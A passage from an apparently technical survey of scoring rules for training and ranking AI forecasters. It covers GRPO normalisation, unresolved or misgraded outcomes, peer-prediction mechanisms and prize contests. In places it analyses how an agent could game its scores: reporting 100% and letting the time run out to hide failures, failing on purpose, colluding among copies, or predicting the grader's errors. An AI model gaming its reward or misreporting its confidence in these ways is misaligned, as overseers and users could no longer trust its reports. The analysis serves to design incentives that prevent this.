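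| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Both models trained with the division had a higher Brier loss than the untrained model (0.731). Invalid answers account for about half of the gap between the two Brier-trained models, but for none of the gap between the two log-trained models. On the forecasts where both models gave valid answers, removing the division still improved the scores significantly, while the differences in accuracy were not significant. Most of the added loss was in the calibration term, because the division made the reported probabilities too extreme. The formula assumes that all the reports in a group rest on the same evidence, but in this experiment the model searched separately for each response. The results therefore support the general prediction but do not test the exact target.

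### Why engineers divide, and what they lose by stopping

The division does less harm in mathematics, where GRPO became popular. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the division changes the objective in large groups from the success rate q to 2 arcsin √q. Raising q still raises this objective, but a small improvement counts about five times as much on a question with a 1% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate.

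*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) similarly finds that the division has little effect when rewards are sparse and free of noise, but is harmful when they are noisy and close together. Rewards for forecasting uncertain events are often of the second kind, since a good report can get a bad score by chance.

Forecasting researchers began dropping the division early. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tried a version without it, arguing that the division shrinks the rare, large penalties that teach a model not to be overconfident. Turtel and colleagues also dropped it in their comparison of five scores. They removed a common penalty for moving away from the original model as well, because it makes the model sacrifice some of its score to stay similar to the original. A very small penalty of this kind seems tolerable,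 since Bereket and Leskovec kept one in the gene experiment and still got calibrated reports.

Removing the division can cause problems when the reward has several parts. In *GDPO* (2026), a study of models learning to call software tools, 76% of answers were correctly formatted with the division. Without it, none were, because the model never learned from the separate format reward. Ye and colleagues had few invalid forecasts in their experiment, so this isn't inevitable. Turtel and colleagues gave invalid answers a fixed reward at least as bad as that of the worst valid forecast (−1 under the Brier score and −8 under their clipped log score), and almost all answers were valid.

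### Rewarding a sampled option

Some models calculate a probability for each option directly instead of writing it as text. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) discusses a reward for such models. The model picks option a with probability r_a, the same probability it reports for that option, and the reward is x_a − r_a, where x_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model picks an option it gave a probability of 70%, the reward is 0.3 if the option is right and −0.7 if it is wrong.

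The average policy-gradient update is

Σ_a r_a (x_a − r_a) ∇ ln r_a = Σ_a (x_a − r_a) ∇r_a = −½ ∇ Σ_a (r_a − x_a)².

The first step uses r_a ∇ ln r_a = ∇r_a, and the second uses the rule for differentiating a square. The last sum is the Brier loss on Brier's original scale, so the average update is exactly half of what direct training on the Brier score would give.

The result depends on the algorithm treating each reward as a fixed number, even though the reward contains r_a. On a yes-or-no question, an agent with a credence of 70% that maximized this expected reward would report 60%, which has an expected reward of 0.02, compared with 0 for reporting 70%. So the reward isn't proper, but the algorithm makes the same update as it would with a proper score. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would distort the target here too, in the same way as before.

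This method is useful when people learn only whether the chosen option was right. For example, if a legal office sends a document to one department and the department rejects it, the office still doesn't know which department should have received it. When the right answer is known, Antunes and colleagues prefer to train on the proper score directly, which leads to the same optimum without sampling noise.

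### Checks for a trainer

The first step is to check which advantage formula the training software uses, because more than one goes by the name GRPO. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with a Brier reward on eight days of live questions, and calibration error fell gradually. They describe the algorithm only as GRPO, so their result is not evidence that dividing by the standard deviation is safe. But in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report that training on outcomes with a proper score makes calibration worse.

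A trainer can also repeat the synthetic test, which needs only a table of probabilities, not a language model. If the true rate is 70% and the reports settle near 99%, the fault is in the algorithm or its settings, because nothing else in the test could cause the error.

During real training, the average score on held-out questions is more informative than accuracy. Overfitting can also lower the held-out score, so it helps to check the training reward too. If reports on events with a 70% chance drift from 70% to 99%, their average log score drops from −0.61 to −1.39, even on the training questions. A lasting fall in the training reward suggests that the updates are not optimizing it.

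A trainer who keeps the division can record the standard deviation of the scores separately for groups where the event happened and groups where it didn't. For questions with similar reports, the ratio of these two standard deviations gives an estimate of p*, and therefore of how far the division is moving the target. The trainer can get this estimate before the reports reach the ends of the scale.

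## Scoring when outcomes are missing or wrongly graded

A strictly proper score needs an outcome to compare with the report, but some questions never resolve, and graders sometimes record the wrong answer. The report with the best expected score may then differ from the forecaster's credence. A trainer can often calculate this difference and remove it.

### When "yes" and "no" resolve at different rates

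Suppose a grader relies on the news to learn whether bills pass. New laws get more coverage than failed bills, so the grader can confirm the outcome for 80% of the bills that pass but only 40% of those that fail. The grader scores only the forecasts for bills whose outcomes it has confirmed.

Write s₁ for the chance that a question resolves if the answer is yes, and s₀ for the chance if the answer is no. A forecaster with credence p expects a score of

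p · s₁ · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · s₀ · S(r, 0),

because unresolved questions add nothing. Dividing by the overall chance of resolving, which the report can't change, gives the expected score of a forecaster with a different credence:

p′ = p·s₁ / (p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀).

A strictly proper score therefore rewards the report p′, the probability that the bill passed given that the question resolved. For a credence of 30%, p′ is 0.24/0.52, or about 46%.

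The ratio s₁/s₀ multiplies the odds of the best report, so missing outcomes don't change that report if both answers are equally likely to go missing. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper score therefore works even when verification is unlikely. If checking is expensive, a trainer can check a random tenth of the outcomes and multiply those scores by ten. The incentive is the same on average, but noisier.

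At the other extreme, a forecast may never be scored if one of the outcomes occurs. Lehmann's example is a firm that asks an employee for the chance that it will go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm does go bankrupt, nobody will be there to pay the employee, so s₁ is zero and the employee does best by reporting 0%, whatever they believe. The same applies to questions about global catastrophes.

Selective resolution is hard to detect from a forecaster's record. Among bills with a 30% chance of passing, 46% of the resolved ones passed, so a forecaster who reported 46% looks perfectly calibrated, while one who truthfully reported 30% seems to have underestimated.

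Deadlines often bias which outcomes are missing. The question "Will this happen by 2036?" can resolve as yes on any day, but it can't resolve as no until 2036. If someone collects only the resolved questions before then, questions like this will be included only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way.

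### Repairs and their assumptions

Some graders count every unresolved question as a no. The score then rewards reporting the probability that the bill passes and the grader finds out, which in the example is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. That report is truthful, but it answers a different question from whether the bill will pass. This does no harm if the question explicitly counts an unconfirmed bill as a failure and people read the forecast that way.

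The grader can remove the bias by multiplying the score by 1/s₁ when the answer is yes and by 1/s₀ when it is no, here by 1.25 and 2.5. The resolution rates then cancel, and the expected score is the same as if every question had resolved. The best report depends only on the ratio of the weights, so only that ratio has to be right. The grader can't estimate it from the resolved questions alone and has to find the answers to a random sample of the unresolved ones. Weighting fails if the forecaster has a better idea than the grader of which bills will get coverage, or if questions with one of the two answers never resolve.

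Medical statisticians face the same problem, which they call censoring, when patients leave a study before their outcomes are known. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for handling it. To apply the method to the Brier score, suppose the question is whether a bill will pass within 12 months, and the grader may stop following the bill before then. Let G(t) be the chance that the grader is still following the bill at month t.

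- If the grader follows the bill for all 12 months and it doesn't pass, the loss is the usual r².
- If the grader sees it pass in month t, the loss is (1 − r)² · G(12)/G(t).
- If the grader stops before either happens, there is no loss.

A no takes the full year to observe, so an early yes is more likely to be observed and gets less weight. If half of the graders last at least 12 months and 95% last at least one month, a bill that passes in the first month gets a weight of about 0.53. After weighting, both answers count as if they had the same chance of being observed, G(12), which is the chance that a grader lasts 12 months. The score is then proper if, among bills that look alike to the grader, when the grader stops is unrelated to when the bill passes. It can be strictly proper only for periods that some grader might observe to the end. Jonkers and colleagues also warn against calculating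 the weights from the forecast being scored. In their simulations, scores weighted this way could rank a wrong forecast above the true probabilities.

A trainer who waits until every question resolves doesn't need to estimate resolution rates, but may not be able to wait years. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the grader could already verify every possible answer. This leaves fewer questions and excludes the long-term ones.

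Even questions with a fixed date sometimes fail to resolve. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions, all due by the end of 2025. An expert checked 100 of them and had to annul three. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the official sources named in the other two didn't publish the necessary figures. From this sample, they estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions.

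### Agents that run out of time

AI agents often have a fixed number of steps to complete a task. At each step, an agent can state its probability of eventually succeeding. If it reaches the limit, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded with more time.

Raghu and colleagues derive an exact score for this case. Let q be the probability, given everything that has happened up to the cutoff, that the agent would go on to succeed. Each of the agent's earlier reports r then gets the score

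q · S(r, 1) + (1 − q) · S(r, 0).

For example, if q is 0.2, each report gets a fifth of the score for success plus four fifths of the score for failure. This is proper because an agent that is 60% confident of success at step 5 should expect the later probabilities, and the outcomes of the tasks it finishes, to average 60%.

A trainer can estimate q by restarting the task many times from the cutoff and counting the successes. Errors in the estimate shift the best report. If half of the tasks reach the limit and the estimates for them are 10 percentage points too high on average, the best report is 5 points too high. The estimate can't come from the agent's own last report, because an agent that said 0% at every step would then get a perfect score on each task it failed to finish.

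A simpler, pessimistic score counts every run cut off by the time limit as a failure. Like the grader who counts unresolved bills as failures, it rewards reporting a different probability, here the probability that the agent will succeed within the limit. That may be more useful to a user who won't allow more time.

Raghu and colleagues tried the pessimistic score on WebShop, a simulated online store. Of 308 tasks, 145 (47%) reached the limit. These tasks were about three times as long as the finished ones, but the agent's stated confidence was almost the same on both. On the finished tasks alone, the recalibrated confidences had an average log score of −0.816. Counting the unfinished tasks as failures raised it to −0.657. The score rose because the agent's reports were mostly low, and low reports score well when the grader records a failure. The agent had not improved at the tasks or at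 forecasting. Another measure of confidence, based on token probabilities, averaged above 50%, and its score fell by 2.07 with the same change.

Both scores assume that the cutoff itself gives no further information about success. A fixed limit can meet this condition, but a monitor that stops agents when they seem likely to fail doesn't. Raghu and colleagues also excluded 192 tasks that ended because the agent produced malformed output, since such errors are probably correlated with failure.

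### Forecasters that can keep a question open

Leaving tasks out is riskier in training than in evaluation, because it gives the agent a way to avoid being scored. Suppose resolved questions earn the negative of the Brier loss and unresolved ones earn zero. If a question resolves with probability s whatever the answer, an honest forecaster expects

−s · p(1 − p),

which rises as s falls. With a credence of 50%, it expects −0.25 if the question is sure to resolve and only −0.05 if the chance is 20%. It therefore gains by choosing vague questions or delaying the answer.

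A forecaster can score even better if it can wait to see how things are going. For example, an agent could report a 100% chance of completing its task, finish if it succeeds, and otherwise keep working until time runs out. No failure ever resolves, so s₀ is zero, p′ is 1, and the agent gets a perfect score by always reporting 100%.

Under the Brier score, a fixed bonus of 1 point for each resolved question removes this incentive, because the loss never exceeds 1, so a resolved question never earns less than an unresolved one. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so the best report stays the same for any given s₁ and s₀. Under the log score, the trainer also has to limit how extreme the reports can be, as with the bonus for correct answers.

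When an agent forecasts its own success, counting cutoffs as failures also stops it from hiding failures by getting cut off. But this brings back the incentive to report 0% and fail on purpose, so the trainer needs to add a bonus for success, as in RLCR.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose every question resolves, but the grader sometimes records the wrong answer. Write e₁ for the chance that it records a no when the answer is yes, and e₀ for the chance that it records a yes when the answer is no. A forecaster with credence p expects the grader to record a yes with probability

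p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)e₀ = e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)p.

A strictly proper score uses only the outcome the grader records, so it rewards a forecaster for reporting the probability that the grader will mark a claim true. If the grader mislabels 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones, a forecaster that is 95% sure a claim is true should report 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 90.5% to maximize its expected score.

| Credence | Best report with 5% errors each way |
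|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 90.5% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% |

The distortion is worst for rare events. A forecaster that believes an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance gets its best expected score by reporting about 1 in 20, because nearly all the accidents in the grader's records would be grading errors.

### Correcting the score

If the error rates are known, the trainer can choose new scores R(r, 1) and R(r, 0) for the two possible grades so that the mistakes cancel on average. Whatever the true answer is, the expected new score should equal the score that the report deserves:

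(1 − e₁)R(r, 1) + e₁R(r, 0) = S(r, 1),

e₀R(r, 1) + (1 − e₀)R(r, 0) = S(r, 0).

Solving these two equations gives

R(r, 1) = [(1 − e₀)S(r, 1) − e₁S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁),

R(r, 0) = [(1 − e₁)S(r, 0) − e₀S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) adapts this correction from machine learning research on mislabeled data. If the grader misgrades 5% of yes outcomes and 5% of no outcomes, a report of 95% has a corrected Brier loss of −0.0475 when the grader records a yes and 0.9525 when it records a no. A forecaster that is 95% sure of a yes expects the grader to record one 90.5% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.0475, which equals p(1 − p), its expected loss with a perfect grader.

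The correction multiplies the variance of the score by 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)², which is a factor of 1.23 with 5% errors each way. The factor grows without limit as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1, where the grades contain no information about the truth.

Wrong estimates of the error rates can make the incentives worse. Suppose the trainer corrects for a 5% error rate but the grader is perfect. A forecaster with a credence of 95% or more then does best by reporting 100%. Under the log score, the expected reward has no upper limit for credences above 95%, because the corrected reward for a yes grade grows indefinitely as the report approaches 100%. Limiting reports to a fixed range keeps the expected reward finite.

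The correction also requires that, once the true answer is given, the forecaster's information says nothing about the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader guesses at random on a tenth of the questions and is perfect on the rest. Its error rates are still 5% on average. If the forecaster can recognize the hard questions, it should report 50% on all of them, even those where it is 95% sure of the answer, and 100% on the other questions where it is 95% sure. (Predictable mistakes are a greater danger when nobody can check the answers, a case that comes later.)

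A trainer can also correct the reports instead of the score. If the forecaster has learned to predict the grader, subtracting e₀ from its report and dividing by 1 − e₀ − e₁ recovers the credence. This turns a report of 90.5% back into 95%. The correction adds no noise to the training reward, but it also requires knowing the error rates.

### How often automatic graders are wrong

Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for an earlier system that resolved forecasting questions by searching the web. A more recent system from Bosse and colleagues uses three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, with a fourth running on Claude Opus 4.5 to settle disagreements. In the 100 questions that the expert checked, this system made four mistakes: one false yes, one false no, and two answers to questions it should have annulled. Its estimated error rate is 4.9%, similar to the earlier system's, with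 a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The correction requires separate estimates of e₁ and e₀, and one error in each direction is far too few to estimate them. A larger sample would take a lot of expert time, since the expert spent an average of 13 minutes carefully checking each question, or about 22 hours for the hundred.

Language models that judge other models' answers can be much less reliable, and they tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, about 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a more extreme case. On the VerifyBench test, the smallest judge accepted 78.6% of wrong answers and rejected 12.2% of right ones.

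If a trainer used that judge to score a model's stated confidence, the model would get its best expected score by reporting 79% for an answer that is certainly wrong and 88% for one that is certainly right. Correcting the score for the judge's errors would multiply its variance by about 118.

The same arithmetic affects a model's measured accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers (e₀ = 0.3) and rejects 10% of right ones (e₁ = 0.1). This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. A model with a true accuracy of 50% is measured at 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% is measured at 84%. The standard remedy, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, is to estimate the judge's error rates on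 a sample that people have checked, then subtract e₀ from the measured accuracy and divide the result by 1 − e₀ − e₁.

### Rare mistakes and the log score

Without a correction for grading errors, the log and Brier scores both reward the same distorted report, but the log score gives a much stronger incentive to make it when the forecaster is nearly certain. Suppose the grader misgrades 2% of outcomes each way and a forecaster has a credence of 99.9%. The report with the best expected score is then about 97.9%. Truthfully reporting 99.9% instead worsens the expected score by 0.0004 under the Brier score and by 0.044 under the log score, about 110 times as much.

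Paleka and colleagues show that the effect doesn't depend on having many near-certain questions. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the grader reverses each answer with probability η. A truthful forecaster has an average log loss of 0.5 + η. It can lower this by never reporting anything below t or above 1 − t, and the best limit is

t = 2η/(1 + 2η).

If 5% of outcomes are wrongly graded, the forecaster should keep its reports between 9% and 91%. This improves its average score by only 0.005, but it makes a 1% risk indistinguishable from an 8% one.

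The log score's main advantage is its sensitivity to small probabilities, and wrong grades undermine that advantage. If the grader's mistakes outnumber the real events being forecast, the log score mostly trains the forecaster to predict the mistakes. A person can reduce the problem by checking cases where a confident report and the grade disagree. But the person has to correct those grades based on the evidence, not the report, or the forecaster could get its own mistakes marked as right.

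### Scoring forecasters against each other

Sometimes no outcome arrives in time to be useful. A trainer might then compare a report with the reports of other forecasters, known as peers. Rewarding agreement alone doesn't work. Lehmann gives the example of a person labeling a photograph who recognizes an Iberian lynx. If the reward depends on matching another person's label, and few people know the species, the answer most likely to earn it is just "lynx".

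The surrogate scoring rules of Liu and colleagues treat a peer as a grader that makes mistakes. The mechanism picks a peer at random and turns its report into a grade, so a report of 70% becomes a yes with probability 70%. It then applies the corrected score above. The peers' error rates are difficult to find without knowing any true answers.

They estimate these from how often peers agree. Let π be the unknown fraction of questions whose answer is yes. A peer's grade is a yes with probability 1 − e₁ on those questions and e₀ on the others. If the peers' errors are independent, the chances that one, two or three peers all say yes are

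α = π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀,

β = π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²,

γ = π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³.

The mechanism can measure α, β and γ, which gives three equations for three unknowns, the share of true answers that are yes and the peers' two error rates. If the measured values are 0.38, 0.22 and 0.1592, for example, either 30% of the true answers are yes and both error rates are 20%, or 70% are yes and both error rates are 80%. To choose between these solutions, the trainer has to know whether most of the true answers are yes or no.

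With enough questions and peers, the expected surrogate score equals the ordinary proper score against the true answer. Telling the truth is then the best strategy whatever the other forecasters do, as long as each forecaster treats all the questions the same way and the peers' reports are informative. The questions must also be similar, such as whether the studies in one journal will replicate.

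Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human answers and forecasts for which the true answers were known. The surrogate scores correlated above 0.8 with the real scores on nine of the sets under the Brier, log and rank-based scores. The surrogate scores were also about 20% too low overall, probably because real forecasters don't fully satisfy the assumptions.

### Bayesian truth serum

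Drazen Prelec proposed another approach in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric one. A second payment rewards accurate predictions of the shares. Suppose 60% of people answer yes, but the average prediction was 45%. Each yes then earns ln(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29.

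Answers earn a reward when they are more common than people predicted. Someone who holds an opinion can take that as evidence that others hold it too. People who don't hold it lack this evidence, so they predict that fewer people hold it. Each person should therefore expect their true opinion to be more popular than the group predicts.

With the Bayesian truth serum, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. This holds in a large group whose members start from the same prior beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, and it is a weaker guarantee than the one for surrogate scores. In the original version, respondents give an answer instead of a probability, but in later versions they give probabilities. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the truth serum to training language models not to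 tell users what they want to hear.

### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use the last forecast in a sequence as a substitute for the truth. Agents arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and add their own. After each report, the market ends with a fixed probability. If the last agent reports R, an agent who moved the forecast from r₀ to r earns

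R ln(r/r₀) + (1 − R) ln((1 − r)/(1 − r₀)).

An agent who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the last report is 80% and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. The last few agents get a flat fee instead.

The mechanism relies on the fact that a rational agent who expects a better-informed person to end up, on average, at 80% should already be at 80%. So an honest agent's best prediction of the final report is its own credence. But the last agent has also seen the earlier reports, and an earlier agent could exaggerate to mislead it. The flat fees limit this by placing several agents with new information between any agent whose pay depends on its report and the end of the market. A single report's influence on the final one shrinks exponentially with the number of those agents.

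Truthful reporting by everyone is an equilibrium if the agents are rational, share the same prior beliefs, and each bring at least a minimum amount of information, and if their pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the true answer. If all the agents collude by repeating the starting forecast, they earn nothing.

The evidence that such mechanisms work on people is weak. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them and found that few had convincing tests, mainly because respondents don't understand how their answers affect their pay. In one of the more promising experiments, people who were paid for predicting an expert team's forecasts made more accurate forecasts than people who were simply asked for a forecast. An AI system in training doesn't have to understand the mechanism, since the rewards change its behavior anyway. But for the same reason, training may lead it to any strategy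 that increases its reward, including collusion.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried a related method on language models. An "expert" model predicts one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model is rewarded with the resulting increase in the log probability that the expert gives to the first model's actual answer. The method restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. The guarantee of honesty assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs. Without that assumption, it holds approximately if the pool of models and experts is large and varied enough.

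### Why copies of one model make poor peers

Copies of a single model tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote in a pool of copies corrects fewer errors than a vote among independent judges. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% if they all make the same errors.

The system of Bosse and colleagues shows some of this overlap. Two of its three Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed on 70 questions. Each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on 100 or more. All three tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed that source, which made them less likely to annul questions. The five annulments in the whole set came from the Claude agent.

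The surrogate score fails when the copies share errors, and the trainer can't detect this from the reports. If the copies always agree, then α, β and γ are equal, and the only solutions to the three equations have the peers always right or always wrong. The trainer picks the first and concludes that the error rates are zero. The score then rewards each copy for predicting what the others say, even when they are all wrong. Liu and colleagues note that if forecasters share other information that lets them coordinate, no mechanism can guarantee honest reports without access to the truth. For copies of a model, that information could come from common training data.

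The other mechanisms weaken for the same reason. With the truth serum, copies that all give the same answer and predict this score ln(1/1) = 0, whether or not the answer is honest. In a self-resolving market, a hundred copies with the same evidence provide no more information than one copy, so the later reports don't reduce the influence of the first.

Using peer models from different developers helps only to the extent that their errors differ. To test whether they do, a trainer can check a random sample of answers by hand and compare the peers' actual error rates with the rates estimated from their agreement. Where checking is possible but expensive, the trainer can also apply a proper score to the random sample without using the peers.

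## Ranking forecasters and awarding prizes

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting its true probabilities. But rewards depend only on the order of the scores in a contest, on a leaderboard, or when a developer picks one of several versions of a model. A forecaster can then raise its chance of coming first with a report that lowers its expected score.

### When only first place counts

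Suppose eleven forecasters predict whether a bill will pass, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize, with ties broken by lot. Ten forecasters report 60%, and the eleventh also believes the probability is 60%. If it reports this honestly, all eleven tie and its chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9%. If it reports 61%, it has the best score whenever the bill passes, so it wins with probability 60%. The exaggeration raises its expected Brier loss by only 0.0001. Any other strictly proper score creates the same incentive to exaggerate, because the report closest to the outcome always scores best.

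The ten rivals can reason the same way. If they all moved to 100%, the eleventh forecaster would have a 5% chance of winning by joining them and a 40% chance by reporting 0%. In one stable outcome, seven forecasters report 100% and four report 0%, although all eleven still believe the probability is 60%. It is stable because no forecaster can improve their chance of winning by switching.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest must include some randomness to make honesty strictly the best choice. A contest without randomness has a finite number of possible winners, but each forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some false reports must do as well as the truth.

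Adding questions weakens the incentive to exaggerate, provided the questions are independent. Aldous (2019) points out that contestants' expected Brier losses differ only because of errors in their reported probabilities, and that luck matters less over many questions. Suppose one forecaster reports 70% and another reports 90% for events that each have a 70% chance. The exaggerator wins 70% of the time on one question, 20% of the time on nine questions, and about 1% of the time on 99.

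Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five numerical questions. One forecaster, who knew the exact distribution behind every answer, competed against 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% with the best distortion found for one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. These gains are probably slightly too high, because Sempere and Lawsen picked the best of many simulated distortions. Distorting a single forecast helped much less in tournaments with more than about ten questions.

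### Many questions that depend on one hidden event

Adding more questions doesn't help if the answers depend on the same unknown event. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that in September 2024 has to forecast the politics and economics of 2025, for example whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest system estimates each probability under both election results and averages them, but a system has a better chance of coming first if it treats one result as certain.

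Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each policy has a 90% chance under one winner and a 10% chance under the other. The honest report is 50%, with a Brier loss of 0.25. A system that bets on the first winner reports 90% every time. Its expected loss is 0.09 if it guessed the election correctly and 0.73 if it didn't, for an average of 0.41. This is much worse than the honest report's 0.25, but half the time the system gets a score that no honest forecaster can match.

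Paleka and colleagues reduce the problem to a toy model. Someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip has a two-thirds chance of heads; if it lands tails, the chance is one-third. The forecasters must predict all these later flips in advance. The table shows the expected log score per flip.

| Report for every flip | Hidden coin is heads | Hidden coin is tails | Average |
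|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but comes second in both columns. With 100 flips, it beats both gamblers only about 4% of the time, when the flips come out nearly even. With 1,000 flips, it almost never wins.

Human contestants have used such strategies openly. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". The winner estimated the chance of winning as the probability of being right divided by the number of competitors with similar predictions. Witkowski and colleagues describe Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games. Landgraf modeled both the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for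 the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Contests that collect every forecast on one date are especially vulnerable to this kind of bet. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) accepted bots and based its rankings and $10,000 in prizes on the forecasts in place on January 17. The questions covered US politics, AI, international affairs and culture, so a few events after that date could affect many answers.

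### Picking the best of many models

Selection can favor overconfidence even if no model is trying to win. Suppose a developer tests three versions of a model on 100 questions that follow the toy model. Training has accidentally biased one version toward heads and another toward tails, while the third reports 50%. The developer keeps the version with the best score. About 96% of the time, that is one of the two overconfident versions.

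The winner's log score on the test is about −0.64 per question. On new questions that depend on a new hidden event, its expected score is −0.75, worse than the −0.69 of the honest version that the developer rejected. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse. It can also affect a public leaderboard that ranks many models, or an engineer who saves a model at many points during training and keeps the one that scores highest.

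There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with AI. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models make such bets, because their answers to related questions are often inconsistent. A model that assumes one election result in one answer and the opposite result in the next gains little from either guess.

Successful bots do not seem to gamble deliberately. Metaculus runs a benchmark for AI forecasters, and its *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate them and cap the most extreme ones. But luck may still decide the order at the top. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers a 2026 tournament with 173 bots, the top ten scores were too close to tell the bots clearly apart.

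### How forecasting platforms score and pay

Some platforms have used scores that reward false reports even without a prize. Sempere and Lawsen found this on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that averaged each forecaster's Brier loss over the time a question was open. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as no after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks are the forecaster's whole record, but if it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of it. The forecaster's report r for those weeks therefore has an expected loss of

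0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²,

which is lowest when r is 74%. The site also drew its "superforecasters" from the top 2% of its users, which gave people a further reason to care about rank.

A ranking by average Brier loss also rewards forecasters for avoiding hard questions. A forecaster with an average loss of 0.16 should expect to raise it by answering any question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly.

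Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a system that avoids both problems. Metaculus averages scores over a question's full planned duration and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. It ranks tournament forecasters by the sum of their "peer scores". A peer score is the amount by which a forecaster's log score exceeds the average log score of everyone else on the same question, multiplied by 100. A forecaster who skips a question gets zero for it. In bot tournaments, Metaculus scores only the forecast standing at one set time.

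Metaculus (2026) runs its main bot tournament three times a year, with $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions each time. It also runs two-week contests with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Spring 2026*, bots had to forecast without human help, and each user could enter only one bot for prizes. Without that limit, a user could enter two bots that bet on opposite results of a hidden event. In the toy model, one of the two would come first about 96% of the time.

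Each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total score, and a negative total earns nothing. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains that Metaculus considered making prizes proportional to the total itself but found that everyone would get a very small share. Under the previous system, one user sometimes won over 90% of the money, according to Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*. Applied to past tournaments, the squared rule would have given the best forecaster an average of 21%. In one past bot tournament on Metaculus, the winner's total was 47% higher than the runner-up's, and the winner's prize was a little over twice as large ($9,658 against $4,477).

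Metaculus calls this rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. To see why, let A be a forecaster's total from the other questions and s its score on one more. The expected square of the new total is

A² + 2A · E[s] + E[s²],

where E stands for the expected value. The middle term rewards a high expected score and therefore honesty. The last term rewards large scores in either direction and therefore risk, but it hardly matters when A is in the thousands. It matters more for a forecaster with a total near zero, especially as Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50.

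The argument fails if the questions depend on a hidden event. Suppose ten forecasters report 50% on each of 100 flips in the toy model, and an eleventh reports two thirds. The eleventh forecaster's expected total is about −590. But about 48% of the time, its total is positive and everyone else's is negative, so it takes all the prize money. The honest forecasters can each expect only about 5% of the prize money. Metaculus gives less weight to questions it judges to be highly correlated, which limits such bets if Metaculus recognizes the connection in advance.

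### Why AUROC doesn't reward truthful probabilities

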